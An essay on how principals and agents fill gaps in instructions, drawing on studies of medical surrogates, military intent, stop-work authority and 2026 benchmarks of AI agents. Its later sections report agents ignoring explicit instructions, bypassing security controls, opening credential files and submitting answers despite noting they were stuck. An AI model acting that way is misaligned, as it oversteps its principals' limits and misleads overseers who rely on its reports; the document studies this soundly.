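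Doctors don't clearly do better. One hospital study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* found that patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time, though bad paperwork may explain some of that gap. *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care* (Douglas, Daly and Lipson, 2017) compared doctors with relatives in three intensive care units. They disagreed about how to weigh survival against quality of life in 36.4% of cases at the start and 55.4% fifteen days later. These figures don't show whether the doctors or the relatives were closer to what the patient wanted.

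### Politicians and financial advisers

Politicians can misjudge what their constituents want across whole districts. Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 American state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' views on nine issues (*Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, 2018). Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. Pilet, Sheffer, Helfer and colleagues interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most made the same mistake (*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, 2023).

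Politicians who knew about this shared error could correct for it, but evidently few do. Elections give them only weak feedback, because each vote covers dozens of issues at once.

Some of the evidence on financial advisers concerns people who knew their clients wanted a good return but were sincerely wrong about how to get it. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared the personal investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers traded too often, chased recent winners and bought expensive funds, just as they told their clients to. Their returns after fees were about as poor as their clients', and they kept investing this way after leaving the industry. Neither a contract without commissions nor a better understanding of their clients would have corrected their beliefs about investing.

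But advisers also seem to misjudge what individual clients want. An earlier paper by the same three economists and Stephen Foerster, *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), found that who a client's adviser was explained more about the riskiness of the client's portfolio than the client's age, risk tolerance and investment horizon combined. The adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted what clients held.

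### Projection, stereotypes and unformed preferences

Those portfolios look like *projection*, where the agent assumes the client wants what the agent would want. Mulley and colleagues warn doctors against asking "What would I do in this situation?" or what they would advise a spouse to do, because the patient may weigh the side effects differently. Doctors may also tend to believe that the treatment they specialise in is the right one. Projection should do the least harm when agent and client are alike, but the agent may not notice when they no longer are.

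*Stereotypes* lead to error when the agent relies on a belief about the client's group. The belief may be wrong about the group as a whole, as with the politicians. Broockman and Skovron suggest that the politicians' belief was wrong partly because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact them. Better data can correct such errors, and Mulley and colleagues want health services to publish what patients with each disease value. But a belief that is accurate about the group can still be wrong about the person. In *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011), 125 women used a decision aid that explained the risks and benefits of each option. Nearly all then understood that keeping the breast offered the same chance of survival as removing it, and 44 of them (35%) chose removal. A surgeon who assumed that women prefer to keep the breast would have misjudged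 those 44.

Sometimes the client has no settled preference for the agent to discover. Nearly 90% of patients in one American study believed that a procedure to widen a narrowed heart artery would reduce their risk of a heart attack, but it doesn't for their condition. A doctor who gave them the procedure because they wanted it would have understood their request but misjudged their interests. Preferences also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper, roughly 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. Some apparent errors by surrogates may come from patients whose answers would have been different a month later.

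Surrogates may also knowingly set the patient's preferences aside. The life-story paper cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on what the patient would have chosen. A surrogate who does this may understand the patient's preferences perfectly well, but most of the studies can't distinguish her from one who misjudged them.

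### What decision aids and interviews change

If patients don't know their options, informing them should change what they choose. In a Toronto trial, 75% of patients with stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries) preferred surgery or a similar procedure, and a decision aid reduced this to 58%. The King's Fund report also cites a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of trials), which found that demand for major elective surgery fell by 20% across 11 trials once patients were well informed.

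Informed patients sometimes choose more treatment. In a study of back pain, informed patients with a slipped disc chose surgery less often (32% instead of 47%), but those with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine, chose it more often (39% instead of 29%). This fits the medical evidence, because slipped discs usually improve without surgery and stenosis usually doesn't. It also suggests that the aids weren't simply scaring people away from operations, since that should have made both groups choose surgery less often.

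Giving patients information may not be enough by itself. *Effects of Decision Aids for Menorrhagia* (Kennedy, Sculpher, Coulter and colleagues, 2002) reports a British trial of women with abnormal bleeding from the uterus. Surgery rates were 48% among women who had ordinary care and 48% among those given a decision aid alone. The rate was 38% among women who received both the decision aid and an interview to clarify what they wanted. The interview seems to have lowered the rate, perhaps because it gave women a clear preference to take to their doctor.

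Something similar may help surrogates. In a small study of 60 pairs in the dementia review, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted the patient's choices better than surrogates who didn't. This is more encouraging than the finding that earlier conversations at home make little difference. The reason may be that families discuss values vaguely, while a researcher asks specific questions.

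Some of the evidence is weaker than its summaries suggest. Mulley and colleagues report that 40% fewer men wanted prostate surgery after learning that it could cause sexual problems, but this figure came from an observational study. According to a footnote in the King's Fund report, a randomised trial found the same drop but was too small to be conclusive, and a later British trial, also too small, found an increase. Mulley and Elwyn disclosed financial ties to organisations that make or promote decision aids. The trials measured what patients chose, so they can't show whether doctors became better at guessing what patients wanted.

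### Tolerated errors and uncounted harm

Agents misread their principals fairly often, as the argument from human delegation requires. Spouses and adult children are wrong about roughly three in ten of the medical choices a patient would make, and politicians misjudge what people in their own districts want. Medicine and representative government still function, so delegation can evidently work despite a good deal of misunderstanding.

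These studies, however, only test choices on which sensible people differ, such as whether to accept a ventilator. Researchers don't ask whether the patient would like to be in needless pain, because everyone knows the answer. A 68% score on the contested questions is compatible with near-perfect agreement on the thousands that nobody thought to include. Critics of the analogy with AI believe that delegation between people works mainly because of this unspoken agreement, and studies of surrogates can't rule that out.

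The argument would also be weaker if results were bad and principals never found out, and there is evidence that this happens. In the British trial, 48% of women under ordinary care had surgery, compared with 38% of those given a structured interview. This means about one woman in ten under ordinary care had an operation that the interview would have led her to decline, and ordinary hospital records would list all of these operations as successes. The true number could be higher, because any women the interview led to choose surgery would offset some of those it led to decline.

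Some of these women may have been nearly indifferent between the options, so not every operation should be counted as a disaster. But judging human delegation by complaints, lawsuits and inquiries makes it look better than it is. A fairer test is to compare what clients got with what they would have chosen, which few professions do routinely.

Surrogates who make medical decisions for patients lack most of the usual safeguards against misunderstanding. They can't ask a patient in a coma what he wants or undo a death. The family and the medical team can check each other's reasoning, but neither knows the right answer. The decision therefore depends mostly on the surrogate's understanding of the patient, and people accept an error rate of around 30% because the alternatives don't seem better.

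### Can language models do better?

Researchers proposed statistical alternatives to surrogates before modern AI. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would use survey data on many people's backgrounds and treatment choices, along with details such as the patient's age, sex and religion, to estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely want. A newer version would train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends personalised prediction, partly because human surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful.

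Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's emails contain real evidence of what the patient wanted, the family and doctors can read them, and that if the emails don't, the model will present what similar people want as the patient's own view.

Ahn, Mao and Lee found much the same pattern outside medicine in a large test, *Item-Mean Surrogates*, published in August 2026. They used four public datasets in which language models had predicted individual people's answers to surveys and experiments. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. The two results show how far the person differed from the average and how far the model predicted they would.

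The models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these differences. In all four datasets, a rule that gave the average answer for every person was more accurate than the model. The relatives who did worse than "always say yes" on the stroke drug were also less accurate than a rule that gave everyone the same answer.

People's answers are partly random, so no predictor could score 100%. To estimate how much of the variation was predictable, Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable, and the model captured less than a tenth of that stable variation.

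Giving the models more background about the person helped only a little. In one dataset, the share explained rose from 0.1% with no description of the person to 2.2% with basic demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier surveys. A simple statistical method explained 9% from the same record, so the record held more information than the model used, though the method also saw how other people answered the question. Training models further on human answers made their predictions more varied, as real answers are, but worse at capturing how a particular person differed from others on a particular question. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the numbers may be out of date.

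None of this shows that a model would do worse than a relative. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* argues that AI might prove more reliable than surrogates, but says research has not yet established how the two compare. Survey questions about policies and products also differ greatly from decisions about ventilators.

In the repeated survey, a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of what was stable and particular to that person on that question. The model, which had a long description of the person but not that answer, captured about 10%. An AI agent that can reach its principal may therefore learn more by asking one question than by reading a long description, as long as it can tell which question to ask.

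## How shared background knowledge fills the gaps in an instruction

A contractor told to "clear out the old storage room by Friday" could ask dozens of questions, including whether to take the ceiling lights. Almost nobody would, because the answers are obvious to both sides. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how this shared knowledge, or common ground, lets people manage with so few words. Some of it is communal, meaning that people share it because they belong to the same group, such as office workers or residents of one city. The rest is personal, and two people build it by seeing and discussing the same things.

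Each side also has to judge what the other knows, and can easily misjudge it. The manager may have assumed that any contractor would look through old office paper before dumping it, and so saw no need to ask for this. The contractor may have relied on the manager to mention anything valuable in the room.

### Completing an eight-word instruction

The listener starts with the words. "Clear out", said of a room, means taking away its loose contents, and "the old storage room" identifies one room only because both people know the building. The listener then considers the likely purpose. Someone who sets a deadline probably needs the space afterwards, so the listener can finish early but shouldn't leave even one desk there after the deadline. Custom and law settle many of the remaining details, such as where the rubbish may go.

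The listener also considers the speaker's situation. A manager who packed the boxes would probably have mentioned anything important in them, so silence suggests that the contents are rubbish. That silence is much weaker evidence if the manager started two months ago and may not know what is in them.

An experienced office contractor would have filled most of the gaps without asking:

| Left out of the instruction | What the contractor would assume | Source of the knowledge |
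|---|---|---|
| What counts as contents | Furniture, machines and boxes go, but lights and fixed shelves stay | Ordinary meaning and trade custom |
| Where it all goes | To a licensed tip or recycler, never the lobby | Law and custom |
| The two dead printers | They go separately, as electrical waste | Law |
| The eleven boxes of paper | They could include records the firm must keep, so someone should look inside | Law and experience of other offices |
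| Why Friday matters | Somebody needs the room next week | The manager's situation |
| Whether the boxes hold the only copies | Nothing, because only the firm knows | The firm's own records or staff |

The contractor in the story lacked the general knowledge about old office paper that an experienced one would have had. Even with it, the contractor couldn't have known that these were the only copies, but would have had a reason to open a box or ring the manager.

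People also fill gaps as they talk. Clark observed that listeners nod, repeat a phrase or look puzzled, and speakers adjust until both think they have understood well enough for the purpose at hand. If the manager had given the instruction in the room instead of sending a written order from another building, the contractor might have pointed at the boxes and asked, "These too?"

### Terms that nobody writes down

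Some gaps in a contract are oversights, but others are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or leave a question to a court that will have better information later. They may also leave out a term that would be easy to write, because rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. For example, a contractor paid for each box removed has little reason to spend time checking what is inside.

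Law and custom fill other gaps, as they did for the worker who walked around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a worker's grasp of such implied terms common sense, but stress that it is common sense about what other people will punish. They argue that a machine acting on these terms would have to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and weigh that prediction against the reward for finishing the job.

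The second ability is harder to copy from human institutions. Suing a robot or refusing to hire it again may not change what it does. But people also avoid wrongdoing when nobody is likely to punish them, because they feel guilt or shame when they imagine others' disapproval. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer whose view people use to judge their own conduct. They suggest designers could build something similar by penalising an AI whenever it predicts that outsiders would judge an action wrongful.

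### How far speakers overestimate what they share

Relying on common ground is risky if speakers misjudge how much there is. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, had people say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. The 40 speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, but often thought their intonation had made the meaning clear.

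Listeners misunderstood speakers 39% of the time, Schonwlad writes in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report. Speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener got the meaning wrong, and thought they had been misunderstood in only 12% of the cases where the listener got it right. (Schonwlad words the 46% differently, but only this reading fits the other figures in the report.) These figures imply that speakers expected to be understood about 72% of the time, but were understood 61% of the time.

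An 11-point gap isn't enormous, and the sentences lacked the context that would normally show who had the gun. The listeners' confidence may matter more for delegation. They were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so their confidence gave them no reason to ask.

Keysar and Henly also tested people who knew the intended meaning but only overheard the sentences. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed that meaning. The manager might therefore learn more by showing the instruction to a colleague who knows about the boxes than by rereading it alone.

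Similarity can make overconfidence worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when they listened to Spanish than to a variety of Chinese. Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more with the Chinese variety, which was closer to their own language, than with Spanish. Listeners felt more confident with the closer language, which helped explain the difference.

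### Giving the purpose along with the order

The standard military remedy for orders that stop fitting the situation is for the commander to state the purpose of the operation along with the tasks. Subordinates can then change the plan and still achieve that purpose. The Institute for Defense Analyses gives the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar, who told his captains that if they couldn't see or understand his signals, they could not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside the enemy's. The US Army has included "commander's intent" in its doctrine since 1982.

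Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well this works. Four US Army battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders for a simulated operation, including a statement of intent, and each battalion's four company commanders drew up their own plans from those orders. The researchers then gave every company commander two surprises. In one, the company couldn't carry out its assigned mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company did better than expected and its commander had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected their company commanders to do in each case, then watched videotapes of them deciding.

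The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53%) as matching their intent. Shattuck and Woods thought this count was too generous. In three cases, the company commander made the expected choice only because they had misread the situation. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions matched (34%).

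Company commanders who matched their battalion commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement. Those who missed the intent generally didn't mention the statement, and some stuck to their assigned mission even when events elsewhere threatened the whole operation. The time they had served under their battalion commanders ranged from a week to 21 months and had no obvious link to how often they matched the intent.

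These officers shared years of training and a professional vocabulary, so 34% is strikingly low. But the researchers chose situations that the written orders didn't cover, and officers presumably do better when the plan still fits. A mismatch also wasn't always a mistake, because the standard was what the commander expected, not how a battle would have turned out.

Stating the purpose of an instruction also has a limit. Suppose the manager had written "clear out the old storage room by Friday, so that the new desks can go in on Monday". The contractor would have understood the deadline better and removed the boxes even more confidently. The records mattered for a reason unrelated to the desks, so the manager would have needed to protect them with a restriction, such as "don't throw away anything we might have to show the tax office".

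### What AI agents know and what they lack

Until recently, machines had almost none of this background. A 2017 US Army Research Laboratory report graded the ways a robot might act on a soldier's intent, largely by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge each required. It warned that communication is impossible if the human and robot have conflicting pictures of the world.

Since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made their argument in 2018, language models have learned a great deal of general background from text. A current model can explain why movers walk around vases and how long firms must keep tax papers. This weakens at least the part of the argument about predicting what people would condemn. Whether a model gives those predictions enough weight when it is close to finishing a task still depends on its training.

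Local facts are harder to learn. No public text records that the only copies of one firm's tax records are in eleven boxes in its old storage room. An AI agent with access to the firm's files might find this out if somebody wrote it down, but often only the person who packed the boxes knows.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured what happens when different parts of an instruction are missing. For each of 48 office and computing tasks, they wrote one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. In one task, they replaced a request to count the lines in a file with a request to "pick a suitable summary". In another, they left out which source of sales data was authoritative.

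Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete instruction, including restrictions the agent had never seen.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
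|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents that weren't given a clear goal or context usually failed to finish, which a user would probably notice. Agents that weren't told the restrictions finished about as often as agents with complete instructions, but every time they finished, they had broken a rule the user would have wanted them to follow.

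The zero for missing restrictions is weaker evidence than it looks. In a published example, the complete request asked the agent to schedule a meeting without opening private profiles or a packet containing credentials. The version without restrictions dropped this ban and the warnings on those files, and it invited the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. A new employee might well have opened the same files. The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because it still ruled out clearly secret material, although it described the files as part of the submission process. Across all the tasks with ambiguous restrictions, agents kept to the intended rules in fewer than half of the runs.

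Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness when given complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have nearly tripled the success rate when the goal was missing from the instructions, but raised it only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

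Answers about restrictions may still be useful. The figures imply that when restrictions were missing, agents asked a question in only about one run in twenty, so few runs could benefit from an answer. An agent can tell it is stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry out a task without noticing that it hasn't been told about a ban. The estimate is also optimistic, because it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

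The models that were best at following complete instructions weren't always good at filling gaps. Two versions of GPT-5.6 had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest, on average, with incomplete ones. All five models did worse with incomplete instructions, which is a problem for the claim that delegation works mainly because of supports rather than understanding. Agents with the same abilities and tools went from succeeding three times in four to one time in three at best, because they had less information. The estimates suggest that answering the questions the agents chose to ask would have made up only part of the difference.

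### When the user did say what they wanted

Users' complaints suggest that missing background is only part of the problem with AI agents. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, weighted towards coding. With a language model's help, they found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 kinds.

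Some of these look like gaps in common ground. Agents took on work outside the task in 7.5% of the descriptions and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. One user spent a long time reviewing an agent's plans because they kept including unnecessary parts, such as a new email service for a project that already had one. An agent can't tell from general knowledge of software what a particular project already has.

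But in another 13.0% of the descriptions, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. More common ground would do little to stop an agent from ignoring what the user has already spelled out. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate short scenarios of each kind of failure. Users generally expected the kinds they rated more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). These included bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without permission. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the pattern, because users who thought a failure plausible but had never experienced it rated it both more serious and harder to notice than users who had experienced it.

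Among users who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the instructions (36% of the remedies they described). After an agent went beyond its task, one user started spelling out the limits of each job and checking the full list of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Such users are writing down what they had assumed was common ground, usually after discovering their mistake.

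### Errors that look right

Wide general knowledge may also make the remaining errors harder to see. A novice who knows nothing about offices might pile the boxes in the lobby, and the manager would notice within the hour. An AI agent managing the same records could look up the law, keep the recent tax papers, order the shredding of everything the law no longer requires the firm to keep, and send the manager a tidy list. If the firm needs its oldest papers for a dispute with the tax office, the agent has made much the same mistake as the contractor, but its more convincing report may keep the manager from noticing.

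In the earlier formula for expected loss, general knowledge lowers m, the chance of a misreading, but may also lower d, the chance that a reviewer catches it. Suppose a novice misreads 20% of tasks and the reviewer catches 80% of those misreadings, so 4% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a knowledgeable agent misreads only 10% of tasks but the reviewer catches half of those misreadings, 5% of tasks go wrong unnoticed, despite the fewer misreadings.

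There seems to be no direct test of this trade-off, though some of the evidence fits it. In the study by Shattuck and Woods, battalion commanders accepted three decisions that differed substantially from their own because the reasoning sounded right. In one task run by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a report on website traffic. It produced identical reports in twelve runs, but broke the access restrictions in five. Someone who read only the reports would have approved all twelve and missed five violations that they could have caught by reading the log of the agent's actions.

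The objection also leaves out the size of the errors. A knowledgeable agent avoids many of the crude mistakes that do the most damage, so its hidden errors could be more numerous and still do less damage in total. Its knowledge can also help it identify which local facts it is missing. An agent that knows that firms in tax disputes must keep their old papers could put "assumes no open dispute with the tax office" at the top of its list of assumptions, and the manager could correct that line before the shredding begins.

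## Stop-work authority and rules for asking when unsure

An AI agent that lists its assumptions still relies on the manager to read the list before the shredding starts. If the manager might not, the agent has to decide whether to stop and ask. Decision theory offers a simple rule, which is to ask when

p × H > c

Here p is the chance that the agent has misread the task, H is the harm an answer would prevent, and c is the cost of interrupting the principal, including any delay. With a 5% chance of misreading and $10,000 of harm, any question that costs less than $500 is worth asking.

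H includes only avoidable harm. If the firm could recover 80% of the loss from its accountant's copies, the same question would be worth at most $100. The rule also implies that an agent should ask when the chance of error is above c/H. If a $20 phone call could prevent $10,000 of harm, that threshold is 0.2%, so a contractor who is 99% sure should still call.

The rule fails if the agent doesn't know it is unsure, because the agent has to estimate p. Suppose one old storage room in ten holds papers that matter, but the contractor puts the chance at one in 10,000. The call is worth $1,000, but the contractor values it at $1. Following the rule more carefully wouldn't help. Waiting for a feeling of doubt wouldn't help either, since the people who misheard ambiguous sentences in Keysar and Henly's experiment felt as sure as those who heard them correctly.

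### Which problems to pass up

Firms usually decide in advance which problems a worker handles and which go to someone else, rather than asking workers to make this calculation for every problem. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models this as a way to reduce how much each person has to learn. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the exceptional or harder ones. The tradeoff is that workers and specialists have to spend time communicating.

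In a simplified version of the model, a worker should learn to handle a type of problem if learning costs less than referring it upward every time it occurs. If learning costs $200 a year and each referral costs $20, it pays to learn the types that come up more than ten times a year. If a messaging app cuts the cost of a referral to $5, it pays to learn only those that come up more than 40 times a year. Cheaper communication therefore leads workers to know less and refer more, as in the full model, and cheaper learning has the opposite effect.

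A language model's general knowledge lets an AI agent handle many rare problems alone. The agent can send a question with almost no effort, but the principal takes as long as ever to answer it. The questions worth referring to the principal are therefore mostly about local facts rather than the hardest problems. Garicano's specialists know more than the workers they help, whereas the principal of a capable AI agent may know less than the agent about nearly everything except what the principal wants.

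Like team theory, the model also assumes that workers recognise a problem they can't solve.

### Who may stop the work, and who restarts it

Some workplaces have formal ways for workers to stop work or ask for help. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a defect or falls behind pulls a cord, which turns on a light and plays a tune to call the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a set point. If the two of them fix the problem before then, the line doesn't stop, which means that many pulls take only a little of the leader's time.

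US regulators made stop-work authority compulsory for offshore oil and gas operations in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven people. The rule covers everyone on the job and requires operators to protect people from reprisals for using the authority.

In American teaching hospitals, training programmes must specify events after which a junior doctor has to contact a senior one, such as moving a patient to intensive care. Stopping treatment would often be dangerous, so the junior doctor continues urgent care while contacting the senior one.

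| Setting | Who acts | What sets it off | What follows | Who decides to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota assembly line | Any worker on the line | The worker notices a problem | The team leader comes, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time | The team leader |
| US offshore drilling | Anyone on the job | The person sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or major environmental harm | Everyone told to stop must do so at once, and the person in charge makes the site safe | The person with ultimate authority over the work, who must record the decision |
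| Teaching hospital | The junior doctor | A listed event, whether or not the junior feels unsure | The junior calls a senior and continues urgent care | The senior doctor |

The Toyota cord and the offshore rule depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. A hospital trigger works even when a junior doctor is confidently mistaken, and juniors who fear looking incompetent don't have to admit doubt. It does this by replacing the junior's own estimate of p with an average that the hospital can calculate in advance. If one transfer in 50 involves a misjudgement that a senior could correct, and each misjudgement costs $10,000, the hospital can justify spending up to $200 on every call, even though 49 in 50 change nothing.

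A trigger covers only the events its designers thought of. The rule "Ring before you throw away any paper" would have saved the tax records, but someone would have had to foresee that paper might matter.

### How workers use the authority to stop

Companies often announce stop-work authority in a signed policy. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry to find out what helps or hinders its use. They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, technical conditions and colleagues as well as the individual's willingness. Workers worried about how others would react, disagreed about how risky a job was, and thought about their job security. The written policy did help by giving them something to point to when they wanted to stop.

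*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a master's thesis, draws on six interviews with people who had worked in dangerous industries in Western Canada. The interviewees described formal stoppages as well meant but counterproductive, because they brought paperwork and possibly a reprimand. In practice, workers prevented accidents by quietly telling a colleague to move out of the way. Six interviews can't show how common this is, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

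Neither study's researchers watched anyone decide. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of fieldwork at a water utility, where the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews. Each crew was either a single operator with a truck or a pair with an excavator. He counted a stop whenever a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so.

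Crews stopped work at least once on more than half of the days observed. In almost half of the single-operator jobs, the operator handed at least part of the work to another crew, sometimes after only looking at the site. A job might need a digger, run past the end of the shift, or cut off many customers' water around dinner time. Operators saw these as decisions about how best to get the job done, not as safety decisions.

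Crews rarely stopped work because of a procedure. They filled in a checklist before each hazardous activity, and the company expected them to cancel the work if they couldn't meet a requirement. All but one crew said a checklist they had used that day included a requirement that was impossible to meet. Some ticked the item anyway, some left it blank and some marked it with a cross, but they did the work in much the same way. Stopping seemed pointless because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same problem.

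The researcher saw one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator who had not opened the checklist found that a job lay inside a rail corridor and rang to ask for a railway observer. This time stopping made a difference, because an observer would make the job safer.

Havinga and colleagues suggest that organisations make stopping easier by giving crews another way to finish the job, preferably one they can arrange themselves. At the utility, a crew could ring the dispatchers, tell them what the job needed and drive to the next one without being asked to justify stopping. One operator dismissed the slogan "zero harm" as a motto, but said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Crews were more reluctant to leave when they had already dug a hole, when customers had no water, or when no other crew was free.

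The finding comes from one company, where dispatchers expected to take jobs back. Members of the public reported most of the leaks, often so vaguely that the first crew mainly had to find out what was wrong. The finding still fits with disappointing results elsewhere. Havinga and colleagues note that courses in speaking up have made some airline crew more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but that research hasn't found that such crew training as a whole improves safety.

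The office manager could apply the lesson by taping off a corner of the car park for anything the contractor isn't sure about. The contractor could then empty the room by Friday without having to decide what the boxes are. But an easy option for doubtful cases helps only an agent who has a doubt, as a repair crew does when it can see that it has no digger.

### How often AI agents notice a gap and ask

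An agent has to notice that something is missing and then ask about it. The chance of asking, *a* in the earlier formula for expected loss, is the chance that the agent notices multiplied by the chance that it asks once it has noticed. The water crews did well at both steps. Research published in 2026 suggests that AI agents often do badly at one or the other.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They took complete research questions and removed the scope (such as a time period or type of patient), the technical terms and the user's preferences. They sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked the user for the missing information, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing. The table gives the range across three sets of questions with all of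 these details removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

On one set of questions with missing information, DR Tulu noticed the gap in 52% of cases but asked about it in only 1%. It might ask more often with a better setup, because its instructions didn't suggest that a question might be incomplete and its public version can't hold a conversation. Stating an assumption didn't protect the user much. In most comparisons, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap, perhaps because agents notice the more serious gaps.

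Users would have had trouble spotting the problem, because the citations supported the text about as well as before. But scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26% to 65%. In one case, the complete question asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote largely about patients coughing up blood, and the report's score halved.

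Those agents had no built-in way to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated colleague. Each of its 300 database and software tasks was missing three to five essential pieces of information, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". The agents could not look up or guess the answers, so they could succeed only by asking about every gap.

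On the database tasks, the four models found between 14% and 61% of the gaps. Their success rates fell from 86–91% with complete information to 5–39%, where success means at least one of three attempts worked. On the software tasks, they found 24–36% of the gaps, and success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. These success rates overstate how often agents fail in ordinary work, because one missed gap was enough to make a task fail. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each gap will find all of them in about one attempt in seven.

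The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and built on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing, but often didn't act on it. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A prompt to "think about what you might be missing" might help the GPT models but do little for Claude.

### Whether agents weigh the cost of asking

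Under the decision rule, an agent should ask less when questions place a greater burden on the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 runs of tasks with missing information. The model asked 266 questions when the instructions described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when they described a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

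The model seems to have dropped the less useful questions first. Its average score on the steps of each task rose from 39% without questions to 56% with the busy executive and 65% with the attentive user. On average, the extra 142 questions each added a little under half as much as the first 124. The model therefore followed something like the rule, although dropping those questions lowered its score by nine points. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of the executive's time, which the experiment didn't set.

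How often a model asks also depends heavily on the situation. Pu and colleagues ran five models on three kinds of task and gave them a tool for asking questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later ran three of the same models on some of the office tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tasks using many software tools (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Code repair (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Gulati and colleagues) |
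|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 23% |
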